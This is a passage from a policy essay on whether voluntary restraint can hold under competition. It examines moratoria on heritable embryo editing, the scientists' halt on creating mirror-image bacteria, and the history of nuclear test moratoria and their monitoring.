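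A five-year halt would have ended in March 2024. In 2021, Kaan, Xafis and colleagues argued in *Germline genome editing* that neither a moratorium nor conventional law was likely to work. They preferred to build a consensus among researchers, backed by indirect regulation. The same year, the main professional society for stem cell research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted".

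### What national law adds

In the United States, federal law imposes the restraint. Clinical trials of new gene therapies need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For about a decade, Congress has used a rider in its annual spending laws to bar the agency from considering any trial involving edited embryos. The rider creates no new crime, but it closes the only lawful route to a pregnancy with an edited embryo, however good the safety data might be.

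Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the rider had "held a line" while the public debate continued. But Congress must renew the rider with each spending law, so a company that wants to remove it needs only to persuade lawmakers to leave it out once. Companies can already do the laboratory work legally. A separate provision bars federal money for research on human embryos, which leaves much of the field to private investors, as happened with in vitro fertilisation (IVF).

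A 2020 survey of 96 countries found that 70 had clear policies against heritable editing and none allowed it. The survey counted policies, though journalists sometimes describe them as 70 laws. Some countries rely on guidelines that a private clinic might be able to ignore. In 2019, WHYY reported that about 30 countries had prohibitions like the American one.

South Africa's rules on heritable genome editing remain unsettled. Its research ethics council published guidelines in 2024 with a section that seemed more open to the practice than other countries' guidelines, then withdrew that section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient groups objected. Legal scholars still disagree about whether an existing law against reproductive cloning applies to heritable editing. A national meeting in October 2026 ended without a decision on whether to permit it.

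These gaps in national law matter because heritable editing requires only a fertility clinic and a few specialists, and parents can travel. Their edited child can grow up and have children in a country that forbids the procedure. Alta Charo, a law professor who advises governments and companies, fears "genome-editing tourism".

### The companies

In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. The Alliance's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) described it as far too risky and ethically fraught for clinical use. ISCT (2025) added that few patients needed it and that other therapies were improving quickly. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing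 of the human germline* pointed out that the call had no legal force.

Most members of these organisations work on treatments for existing patients, so they would give up little under the moratorium. It might even help them, because harm to an edited child could turn the public against gene editing in general. Lanphier raised the same concern in 2015. Their objections may still be right, but their willingness to abstain is weak evidence that the restraint can survive competition. The companies that hoped to profit from heritable editing had not joined.

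Bootstrap Bio, a start-up that promises on its website to make genetic technology as ordinary as eyeglasses, was among them. The Center for Genetics and Society, citing a Bloomberg report based on information for investors, wrote that the company might start pregnancies in Honduras in 2026 or 2027. According to Undark, a co-founder suggested a more limited plan to test gene editing on adults in Próspera, a Honduran economic zone with loose rules for clinical studies.

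Cathy Tie and Eriona Hysolli founded Manhattan Genomics, which lobbied to change the American rider. It closed in March 2026, and Tie blamed "co-founder conflict", so its closure is not evidence that professional disapproval works. She soon started a successor, Origin Genomics, which says it will operate only in the United States. Tie had a personal relationship with He Jiankui after his release but says he has no role in the company.

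Preventive, founded in San Francisco in 2025 by the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington, has better-known backers, including Brian Armstrong, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and the family office of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. It has raised $30 million, according to a *New York Post* article quoted in Rappoport's blog post *Designer babies coming?*. Katherine Long, who investigated the company for the *Wall Street Journal*, said in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that Preventive's executives had privately claimed to have found an interested couple. Harrington denies this and says the company will not bring a baby to term until research has shown that the method is safe.

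Long also reported that Preventive was considering work in the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing was legal. That may mean only that no law there forbids it, because Wits University found that no country had a law explicitly permitting heritable editing.

The companies have a serious argument. Couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can usually have IVF and choose an unaffected embryo, but this doesn't help if every embryo will inherit the disease, and it can fail if the couple produces few embryos. If one parent carries a single copy of a dominant disease gene, each embryo has an even chance of inheriting it, so a couple with three embryos has a one in eight chance that all three will be affected.

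A couple who spoke to NPR for *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) had tried for years to avoid passing on a condition that causes bowel cancer. Several rounds of IVF produced one healthy embryo, but the pregnancy ended in miscarriage. They have invested in Origin and donated three affected embryos for its research. Tie argues that if scientists can prove the technology safe, it would be unethical not to pursue it. She promises independent oversight and hopes to collect enough data to persuade Congress to drop the rider.

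Editing could also be much cheaper than treating a patient later. Harrington has estimated that it might eventually cost $2,000 to $5,000 per IVF cycle, while gene therapies for existing patients often cost millions of dollars.

Critics reply that very few couples have no other option. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involved parents who were certain to pass on a disorder. There may be thousands of such couples in sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is common, but they are an unlikely first market for an expensive new procedure. Offering editing to couples with few embryos would help more people. But clinics would probably have to edit before they could tell which embryos were affected, which would expose healthy ones to the risk as well.

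The small number of patients makes some scientists suspect that the companies really want to sell enhancements. Fyodor Urnov of the University of California, Berkeley, who signed the 2015 call with Lanphier, told NPR they were in the business of "baby improvement". Preventive and Origin both say they are interested only in disease, but at a conference in June 2025, the biotech founder Max Berry argued that editing offered no real benefit for disease because parents could already select embryos, and that its only purpose was enhancement. But traits such as intelligence depend on many genes and on upbringing, so the larger market for enhancements may not exist for a long time.

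In November 2025 the three organisations restated their position in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* and urged regulators, funders, journals and scientific societies to deny legitimacy to anyone pursuing heritable editing outside established rules. Losing grants and publications can end an academic career, but a company can operate without either if it has private investors and paying customers.

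Patent holders may have more influence over companies. The Broad Institute licenses several CRISPR tools, and its written licences prohibit using them for heritable editing. A company that ignored this could be sued wherever the patents apply. Non-profit laboratories, however, can use the tools for internal research without a licence.

### How much the norm has achieved

Heritable editing is already possible. He Jiankui did it in 2018 with cruder tools than companies have now, and Urnov told KQED that editing an embryo in the way Preventive proposes was, "unfortunately", feasible. But nobody can yet do it safely, and one injured child could destroy a company, so companies have their own reasons to wait for a safer method. The absence of known births since He's experiment is therefore weak evidence that professional condemnation works, because most people capable of trying would probably have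 waited anyway.

The norm has had some visible effect on companies that want to edit embryos. They promise to put safety first, disclaim any interest in enhancement and look for places with fewer rules. This suggests that open defiance would harm them, but it doesn't show how long they would wait if they thought the method was ready.

In 2026 that point came somewhat closer. Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University released a preprint on editing two well-studied genes in newly fertilised human eggs. The team used base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. A Cambridge team led by Kathy Niakan used the same technique in embryos to study early development. Both teams found that base editing reduced the risk of the large chromosome errors caused by older methods, but still saw mosaicism and unintended edits, as CNN's Katie Hunt reported in *New breakthroughs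 may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (2026). Egli compared the progress to the first few steps of a long stairway.

In June, the Columbia results prompted Knoepfler to make a new call for a temporary moratorium in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026). He supported laboratory research like Egli's but thought the science was moving too fast to leave pregnancies unrestricted. In August, Smith and Hunt argued in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026) against clinical use for at least another ten years. Both had helped prepare the 2025 call, so their preferred date had already moved from 2035 to 2036 or later. They also wanted the moratorium to continue until society reached a consensus, the same condition set in 2015, when nobody knew how to judge whether it had been met.

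In November 2026, however, the ethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argued that new ways of reversing an edit weaken the case for prohibition, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026). Reversibility would answer the worry that a mistake could pass to later generations, but it would do less for a child the mistake had already harmed.

No company had publicly announced a pregnancy by late November 2026. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, said in June 2025 that the technology was three to five years from clinical use. The three organisations thought understanding the risks would take much more than a decade. If Amato is right, companies could be ready between 2028 and 2030, at least five years before the ten-year moratorium is due to end. They would then have to lobby Congress, wait or go abroad.

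## Refraining before the work is possible, the case of mirror-image bacteria

Nobody has a technique for making a mirror-image bacterium, an organism whose molecules would all be reversed versions of those in ordinary life. Companies that want to edit embryos, by contrast, can start from a technique that has already produced children. Several scientists who had hoped to make a mirror-image bacterium publicly gave up the goal in 2024 and asked everyone else to do the same, although they thought the work was at least ten years from being possible.

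### Molecular handedness

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. Life uses almost exclusively one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed building blocks in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite of both. Its parts would still fit one another, so in isolation it should live and divide like an ordinary bacterium. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that evolution could not produce one, because it proceeds in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once.

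Mirror-image bacteria could be dangerous because other organisms' immune systems may not detect them. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, and a reversed molecule may not fit their receptors. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, reports that Hand changed his mind when he looked at the earlier steps of the immune response. If immune cells never detect the invader, the body may not get as far as making antibodies.

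Outside the body, viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to consume it. It would find less food than its rivals, but some nutrients have no handedness, so it would not necessarily starve. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

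All of this is inference, because nobody has observed a mirror organism. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies, but a protein is much simpler than a bacterium. Some scientists point out that certain sugars on the surface of cells occur in both mirror-image forms, even in disease-causing microbes, and that the immune system can recognise both.

### From a research goal to a warning

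Chemists at Purdue University pointed out the danger of mirror-image bacteria in 1992, after another team had made the first mirror-image protein. Few biologists took up the concern, because building a whole mirror-image organism seemed impossibly remote. In February 2019 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists to suggest ambitious research, and they chose mirror bacteria as a leading candidate. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," recalled John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute. The NSF awarded $4 million that year to a group that wanted to build mirror cells, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). Chinese and European funders supported related projects.

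Glass later noticed that the 2019 meeting had included no immunologists or infectious disease specialists. The doubts came from outside the meeting, after Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, began paying Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study biological risks, including this one. In February 2022 Esvelt described his worries to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, and they could not find one either.

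By early 2024 a larger group was trying to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. It included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the 2019 grant. She and Glass both ended up convinced that the hypothesis was right. Their change of mind is more persuasive than the original warning because both had a career interest in finding that the danger was small, whereas a group that forms around a worry may not be the best judge of it.

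### The paper in *Science*

Adamala, Glass, Relman and 35 others published their conclusions in *Science* in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms, even weakened ones designed to survive only in a laboratory. They recommended that research with this goal "not be permitted" and that funders declare they would not support it. They also called for steps to prevent anyone from producing a complete set of mirror genes or proteins.

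They estimated that the capability was "likely at least a decade away". Two of them, writing in Think Global Health, gave a range of 10 to 30 years. George Church, another of the 38, has sounded more concerned. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes him as saying that someone "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work, though that person would still be far from succeeding.

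The paper's condition for ending the halt was "compelling evidence" that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers. That puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead. But the paper named nobody to judge the evidence, the same gap that the 2015 summit left on heritable editing. The evidence would also be hard to get, because the direct test would be to make the organism. Safer experiments can settle part of the question. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, told Ireland that laboratories could check fairly easily whether the immune system would miss mirror-image material. A reassuring result would weaken the case for a halt, but tests on individual molecules can't show how a living population would behave in a body or a field. Unless the scientific case for the halt proves unsound, it could last indefinitely, and Esvelt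 thinks that may be right.

### Responses since the warning

In February 2025 scientists met at Asilomar to mark fifty years since the recombinant DNA conference. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. The organisers accepted any statement that at least 10% of attendees endorsed, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, so accepting this one did not mean that the whole meeting agreed.

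The Institut Pasteur in Paris held a conference on the risks in June. In September, scientists met in Manchester to discuss which research to restrict, and the US National Academies held a workshop in Washington. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and issued a non-binding recommendation for a precautionary global moratorium, as it had for heritable editing in 2015.

WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, published in February 2026, said that mirror life seemed to offer few benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. It referred governments to WHO's existing guidance on risky research and did not call for a moratorium. In March, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board issued a brief, *Mirror Life*, which recommended agreeing on "red lines", perhaps through a dedicated global forum, well before anyone could make a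 mirror organism.

These responses are less independent of one another than they look. The WHO document relies heavily on the *Science* paper. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that eleven of the paper's authors advise, requested the Washington workshop and worked with the hosts of other meetings. A German government committee on biological safety provided a more useful check because it examined the 2024 analysis for itself. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) reports that the committee supported the main findings, although Relman is not a neutral source.

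Funders have done more than scientific bodies to turn the warning into a commitment. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has said it will not fund research leading to a mirror microbe, and Renaissance Philanthropy made a similar announcement in November 2025. The most important refusal came from the US government, one of whose agencies was funding work towards mirror-image organisms in 2019. In July 2026, the government included the creation of these organisms in its new policy against funding dangerous biological research.

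Elsewhere the commitments are weaker. By February 2026, UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, had only added mirror biology to a list of topics with "potential misuse risk". Ireland reports that the Chinese and European projects have shrunk or ended, but doesn't mention any promise by their funders to refuse new ones. Cuéllar and colleagues think such promises need to cover as many funders as possible, especially the largest, or researchers will find another funder that is willing. Fady was disappointed that no major scientific body had declared a moratorium, because he thought a promise not to work directly towards mirror life should be uncontroversial.

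### Why stopping now costs so little

No company sells anything made with mirror bacteria, and nobody has a factory or a half-finished organism to write off. Only a few scientists ever aimed to make mirror bacteria. Cuéllar and colleagues suggest that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might produce them sooner. The 2019 NSF grant was less than 1% of that, so abandoning the goal wasted very little money.

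The clearest practical use for mirror bacteria would be making mirror-image molecules. These molecules are promising drugs because the body breaks them down slowly and tends to react to them only mildly. But chemists can already make many of them without living cells, and WHO thinks that better chemical methods could supply enough for medical needs. Adamala and colleagues recommended no new restrictions on this work. A company developing a mirror-image drug can therefore support a halt on mirror bacteria without changing its plans.

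Companies also have less incentive to defect from a moratorium while the work is far from possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mirror bacterium would earn a company 100, but only after 15 years and with a 25% chance of success. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the prospect is worth about 5 today, before counting the cost of the research. If scientific progress cut the wait to three years and raised the chance of success to 75%, the prospect would be worth about 55, so the incentive to defect would be more than ten times as strong even though the product itself would be no more valuable.

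Cuéllar and colleagues argue for early action partly by comparing mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons. In January 1946 six governments proposed a UN commission on atomic energy, but the United States had already bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many countries were unwilling to give up the option of building nuclear weapons. No country has mirror bacteria yet, and they offer no obvious strategic advantage. Adamala and colleagues add that a first success would be hard to contain, because others could copy the method or remove any safeguards. Rules made after the first mirror bacterium is created might therefore be too late.

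Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, called the concerns about mirror-image bacteria "very theoretical" and said that bans on research or funding would put "the cart before the horse", according to Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*. Her objection is weak against a ban on building the organism itself, since almost nobody would lose from one, but it is stronger against restrictions on earlier steps, because scientists would give up useful work over a danger they can't yet measure.

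### Which earlier research to stop

James Smith, who leads the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, told Ornes that nobody really believed anyone should make mirror life given the present evidence. The dispute is mostly about research that might lead to mirror life, and much of the dispute concerns the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins.

| Research | Position in the 2024 paper | Main disagreement |
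|---|---|---|
| Creating a mirror organism | Do not permit or fund it | How likely and how dangerous it is |
| Making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins | Prevent it | How to define and enforce the limit |
| Building a mirror ribosome | No specific recommendation | Whether its medical value justifies the risk |
| Making individual mirror molecules | No new restrictions | Whether some could be hazardous themselves |

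Adamala would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, because she thinks the remaining steps to a self-replicating organism would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016. He writes in *Mirror of the unknown* (Zhu, 2025) that success is still years away and that the simplified ribosome could make only short chains and small proteins. He expects it to speed up the search for new drugs considerably. He notes that nobody can yet assemble a self-replicating cell of ordinary handedness, even from parts taken from living things.

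Zhu has an obvious interest in continuing his research, but he is also one of the few people who know from experience how hard it is. His group needed nearly four years to make one large mirror-image protein. Smithsonian magazine also quotes his warning that some mirror molecules could be toxic or become pollutants. He thinks it should be uncontroversial to prohibit organisms or molecules of either handedness that could endanger health or the environment, and he would prefer general safety rules to a special limit on mirror biology.

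Fady suggested a compromise in which scientists could use mirror ribosomes outside cells if they never put them into a living organism or synthetic cell. This would preserve most of the medical benefit, but it would rely on laboratories that already had the ribosome to keep a promise to stop one step later, when stopping would be harder. Participants in the Washington workshop discussed identifying clear technical milestones at which researchers would pause to review the evidence. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) also records the view that it was premature to choose measures to reduce the risk.

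Other scientists doubt that anyone can judge the risk well enough to draw a line. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, and that the risk was very hard to assess because so much was unknown. Yet at the workshop he suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Someone can think a disaster unlikely and still want to pause before the step that would make it easier.

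Some doubters work in the mirror-image drug industry. David Van Valen, who founded a company developing mirror-image peptide drugs, thinks most of the concerns are "overblown". Sven Klussmann, whose company develops mirror-image DNA and RNA drugs, warned against restricting research too early. Neither company needs mirror-image bacteria, but a limit on mirror-image ribosomes could affect the industry's production costs.

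Work on mirror molecules gives researchers a substitute for creating mirror bacteria, which makes restraint easy today but may weaken it later. When Genentech built an insulin gene from chemicals in the 1970s, its substitute took the company away from the research that worried people, whereas work on mirror molecules leads toward it. The UN advisers warn that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so more people could attempt it. A halt that covers only the final step, creating the bacteria, would allow all of that progress.

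### The missing test

No competitor has yet tested this restraint. Two of the paper's authors say that, as far as their team knows, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped. That may well be true, but no member of the team has had to hold back while a rival came close to success, and no outsider has stood to gain a product by going ahead.

Glass told Noema he could imagine a future drug company that would test this restraint by promising to build mirror life that was "completely safe" and asking the public to trust its containment. Such a company could ignore the foundations' refusals if it had private investors, and the American policy would only deny it federal money. The embryo-editing companies already promise to put safety first, and they found investors before they had shown that their method was safe.

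## Matched restraint and monitoring in the nuclear test moratoria

The states that stopped testing nuclear weapons had working bombs, plans for better ones and rivals who might overtake them. Competition has therefore put much more pressure on their restraint than on the restraint on mirror-image bacteria. A halt that began in 1958 lasted less than three years, and no other nuclear power matched the Soviet halt that began in 1985. The moratoria of the 1990s have lasted far longer, although the United States now accuses Russia and China of secretly breaking theirs.

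### The halt of 1958–1961

In August 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War agreed in Geneva on an outline for a monitoring system. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of treaty talks, provided the Soviet Union did not test either. The talks opened on 31 October. A week later Eisenhower complained that the Soviet Union was still testing (*Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, 1958). He considered the United States released from its offer but decided to continue the suspension for the time being. The Soviet tests stopped, and Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all refrained from testing until September 1961.

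The three governments had no treaty and no inspectors, and American officials soon doubted that the planned monitoring would work for underground tests. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* from December 1959, the Geneva experts had relied largely on data from a single underground explosion. More American tests in October 1958 suggested that such explosions would be harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had assumed. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* reported that Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, argued on television that the country must not fall behind.

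Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, issued on 29 December 1959, announced that the halt on nuclear testing would expire in two days. The United States would then be free to test, but would give notice first. It continued to refrain from testing, though it had not promised to. The Soviet Union had said it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did.

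France exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960 and tested three more by April 1961. It had never joined the halt, but it was an ally of the United States and Britain, so the Soviet government could argue that French tests helped all three.

At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, citing the French tests and the crisis over Berlin, and it exploded the first bomb on 1 September. Kennedy (1962), in *The President's News Conference*, said the series included 40 to 50 tests and that the Soviet Union had prepared it in secret while negotiations continued. According to Soviet records published later, the number was closer to 60. One of the bombs, with a yield of about 50 megatons, produced the largest man-made explosion ever.

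Preparing in secret gave the Soviet Union an advantage that detection could not remove. Other governments knew about the first test almost at once, but the United States was not ready to respond in kind. It carried out a small underground test two weeks later and did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. A slow response rewards a defector just as slow detection does in the repeated game. The two countries together carried out more than 170 tests in 1962. A year later, they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which still allowed underground tests.

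The Soviet Union probably had more to gain from resuming tests than the United States. By the end of 1958 the Americans had carried out more than twice as many, so the halt preserved an American lead. Computers of the time were also a poor substitute for real explosions.

### The unmatched Soviet halt of 1985–1987

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, that American weapons still needed testing and that nobody could adequately verify a ban.

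Gorbachev extended the halt several times. In 1986 he let American scientists from a private organisation set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The United States carried out more than twenty tests during the halt, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

The Reagan administration preferred that both sides keep testing rather than both stop, so evidence of Soviet restraint gave it no reason to stop. The seismometers would have been valuable in an assurance game, where each side prefers to stop if the other does.

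### How the moratoria of the 1990s began

The Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test in October 1990. A protest movement in Kazakhstan pressed Moscow to close the test site there, and in October 1991 Gorbachev declared a one-year moratorium. France announced a halt to its own tests in April 1992.

In the United States, the halt began in Congress, where members of both parties responded to the Soviet halt with a bill for a matching one, according to *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, a paper from the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns against testing. President George H. W. Bush objected strongly but signed it in October 1992 because it was part of a larger spending bill. Britain tested its weapons in Nevada, so the American halt stopped British tests too. The tower for Icecap, a joint test that was nearly ready at the time,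 was still standing decades later.

A 1992 law banned American underground nuclear tests after September 1996, but the ban would lapse if a foreign state tested after that date (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, 2025). It lapsed when India tested in 1998, and the American moratorium has since depended on the decisions of successive presidents.

The US halt survived several tests by other countries in its first years. In July 1993 President Clinton extended it on the understanding that no other country would test. China tested that October, and Clinton let the extension stand. China conducted seven tests from then until July 1996, when it declared a moratorium. France ended its own halt in September 1995 under a new president, Jacques Chirac, and conducted six tests by the following January.

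France and China both said they needed a final series of tests before they could accept a permanent ban. Hall (2026), in *30 years later*, writes that these announcements strained the treaty talks. But the talks had a target date of 1996, and neither country was asking to test indefinitely. The United States and Russia had built their arsenals on many more tests, so they could wait a few months for France and China to finish with little risk to those arsenals. Answering every test with another would probably have ended the moratorium before the treaty was ready.

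Negotiators in Geneva finished the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the summer of 1996, but India blocked its adoption there, which required consensus. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

| State | Tests | Last test | Position on the treaty, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | September 1992 | Signed, not ratified |
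| Soviet Union/Russia | 715 | October 1990 | Signed, withdrew ratification in 2023 |
| France | 210 | January 1996 | Ratified |
| United Kingdom | 45 | November 1991 | Ratified |
| China | 45 | July 1996 | Signed, not ratified |
| North Korea | 6 | September 2017 | Not signed |
| India | 3 | May 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | 2 | May 1998 | Not signed |

The totals come from the Arms Control Association and leave out any secret tests. They count joint American and British tests once, under the United Kingdom.

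### What an unratified treaty still requires

The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, so each of them has a veto. Nine have not ratified it. Six are in the table above, and the other three, Egypt, Iran and Israel, have only signed it, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, when the monitoring network was unfinished and nobody knew how well the United States could maintain its weapons without tests. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted the same status as the United States.

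A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it is still legally obliged not to defeat the treaty's "object and purpose", unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join. In 2016 the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain jointly said that a nuclear test explosion would defeat the object and purpose of the test ban treaty. These five therefore have a somewhat firmer obligation than a moratorium alone would give them.

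The American obligation is less secure than it was. The first Trump administration announced in 2018 that it would not seek ratification, and a government lawyer could present that announcement as a clear refusal to join. But the United States never withdrew its signature, and in 2025 its diplomats said only that it was "not currently pursuing" ratification.

### What the monitors can detect

The treaty's organisation in Vienna has been building a monitoring network since 1997, and more than 90% of the planned 337 stations and laboratories are ready. Seismometers record vibrations in the ground, while other instruments pick up low-frequency sound in the air and the oceans. An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, whereas in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other. The resulting waves usually differ enough for analysts to tell an explosion from an earthquake.

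The network has stations that sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, because seismic waves cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear. This material can take days or weeks to reach a station, and a well-sealed underground test may release hardly any.

Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026 that the network can detect a nuclear explosion of 500 tonnes of TNT or more anywhere in the world (Черненко, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*). The Hiroshima bomb was about thirty times as powerful. The network's designers had aimed for a limit of 1,000 tonnes. The network also detected all six North Korean tests. But Floyd said it would never detect explosions with yields close to zero, because it wasn't designed to.

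Inspectors could investigate smaller explosions on site, but only once the treaty is in force, so for now they hold exercises. In November 2026, about 250 experts took some 150 tonnes of equipment to Namibia to investigate a simulated test, according to Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026). It was the organisation's third exercise of this kind, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

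The next table shows how much a state with long experience of nuclear testing might gain from tests too small for monitors to detect. It simplifies a 2002 assessment by the US National Academy of Sciences, which the Arms Control Association reprints.

| Yield in TNT equivalent | Could a state hide it? | What an experienced state could do |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 tonnes | Probably | Check that an accident would not set off a weapon |
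| 0.1 to 10 tonnes | Probably | Confirm the design of a simple bomb of about 100 tonnes |
| 10 tonnes to 1–2 kilotons | In some circumstances | Test compact small bombs and partly develop the first stage of a hydrogen bomb |
| 1–2 to 20 kilotons | Probably not | Fully develop some first stages and small hydrogen bombs |
| Over 20 kilotons | No | Develop new designs for large hydrogen bombs |

The monitoring is therefore best at catching the tests that would matter most. A state could cheat a little for years without much risk, but that would not give it a new generation of large weapons. The middle of the table is uncertain, because tests there could be useful and a careful government might still hide them.

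### Simulation as a substitute

The United States has spent heavily on alternatives to nuclear tests. Its Stockpile Stewardship Program, which began in 1993, uses computer simulations, laboratory experiments and data from old tests to judge whether the weapons still work. Scientists also carry out subcritical experiments in Nevada, in which explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Congressional Research Service counted 34 of these between 1992 and August 2025. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, plans to reach three a year by 2030. It asked Congress for $4.2 billion in 2026 funding for the research budget that pays for these experiments and much other work.

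The directors of the three weapons laboratories must report every year on the state of the arsenal, including whether a test would help resolve any problem. In *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone*, Spaulding (2026) says the remaining questions are mostly about ageing materials and small departures from a weapon's intended yield. He thinks well-instrumented laboratory experiments are a better way to answer them than a single explosion. Spaulding works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes testing, but the weapons laboratories hold a similar view. According to an analysis by the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, no American official has claimed a technical need to resume testing.

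Simulation is a weaker substitute for testing when the designs are new. The National Academies concluded in 2012 that experienced nuclear states would probably need several tests of more than a kiloton to deploy strategic weapons outside the range of designs they had already tested. The moratorium has therefore constrained its members, though much less than it would have without simulation.

The moratorium also does not benefit its members equally. Simulations depend on data from real explosions, and the United States has data from 1,030 tests against China's 45. The United States therefore has the best reason to keep the moratorium, while China has a stronger technical reason to want it ended. China has nevertheless kept to a declared moratorium since 1996, and no government or institute has published conclusive evidence that it cheated.

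Subcritical experiments make the moratorium easier to accept but harder to verify. China, Russia and the United States still work at their old test sites, and from outside a permitted experiment can look much like a very small forbidden test. The sites also help all three stay ready to resume testing. American policy is to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential order, although the Arms Control Association thinks a simple demonstration might take only 18. A government that keeps its readiness too low risks being caught unprepared, as the United States was in 1961, while one that raises it sharply may convince its rivals that it is about to test.

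### Tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea

India tested on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan responded with its own tests before the end of the month. Official counts list two tests for each country, fewer than the number of explosions each announced, because the usual method counts bombs set off together as one test. North Korea carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017, bringing the three countries' total since the treaty opened for signature to ten.

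When India, Pakistan and North Korea tested, none of them had signed the treaty or was observing a declared moratorium, so their tests did not break either kind of commitment. India and Pakistan each declared a moratorium after their 1998 tests, and Pakistan has promised not to be the first in the region to resume. North Korea announced one in 2018, but Kim Jong Un said less than two years later that he no longer felt bound by it.

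Pakistan's response to India shows how quickly a rival can follow when the balance between two countries is at stake. The larger powers did not resume testing, although American law allowed the United States to do so after India's first test of 1998. Ten tests by countries with much smaller arsenals gave them little reason to change their plans. France's few tests did more damage to the earlier moratorium in 1960 and 1961, because France belonged to one of the two rival alliances.

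No country is known to have exploded a nuclear weapon since North Korea's last test on 3 September 2017. By Spaulding's count, this became the longest period without a test since 1945 in January 2026, and it had passed nine years by late November.

### Accusations of secret low-yield tests

On 30 October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered the testing of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. Three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the tests would not be nuclear explosions. Lendon (2026) reports in *Good news* that President Putin ordered Russian preparations on 5 November.

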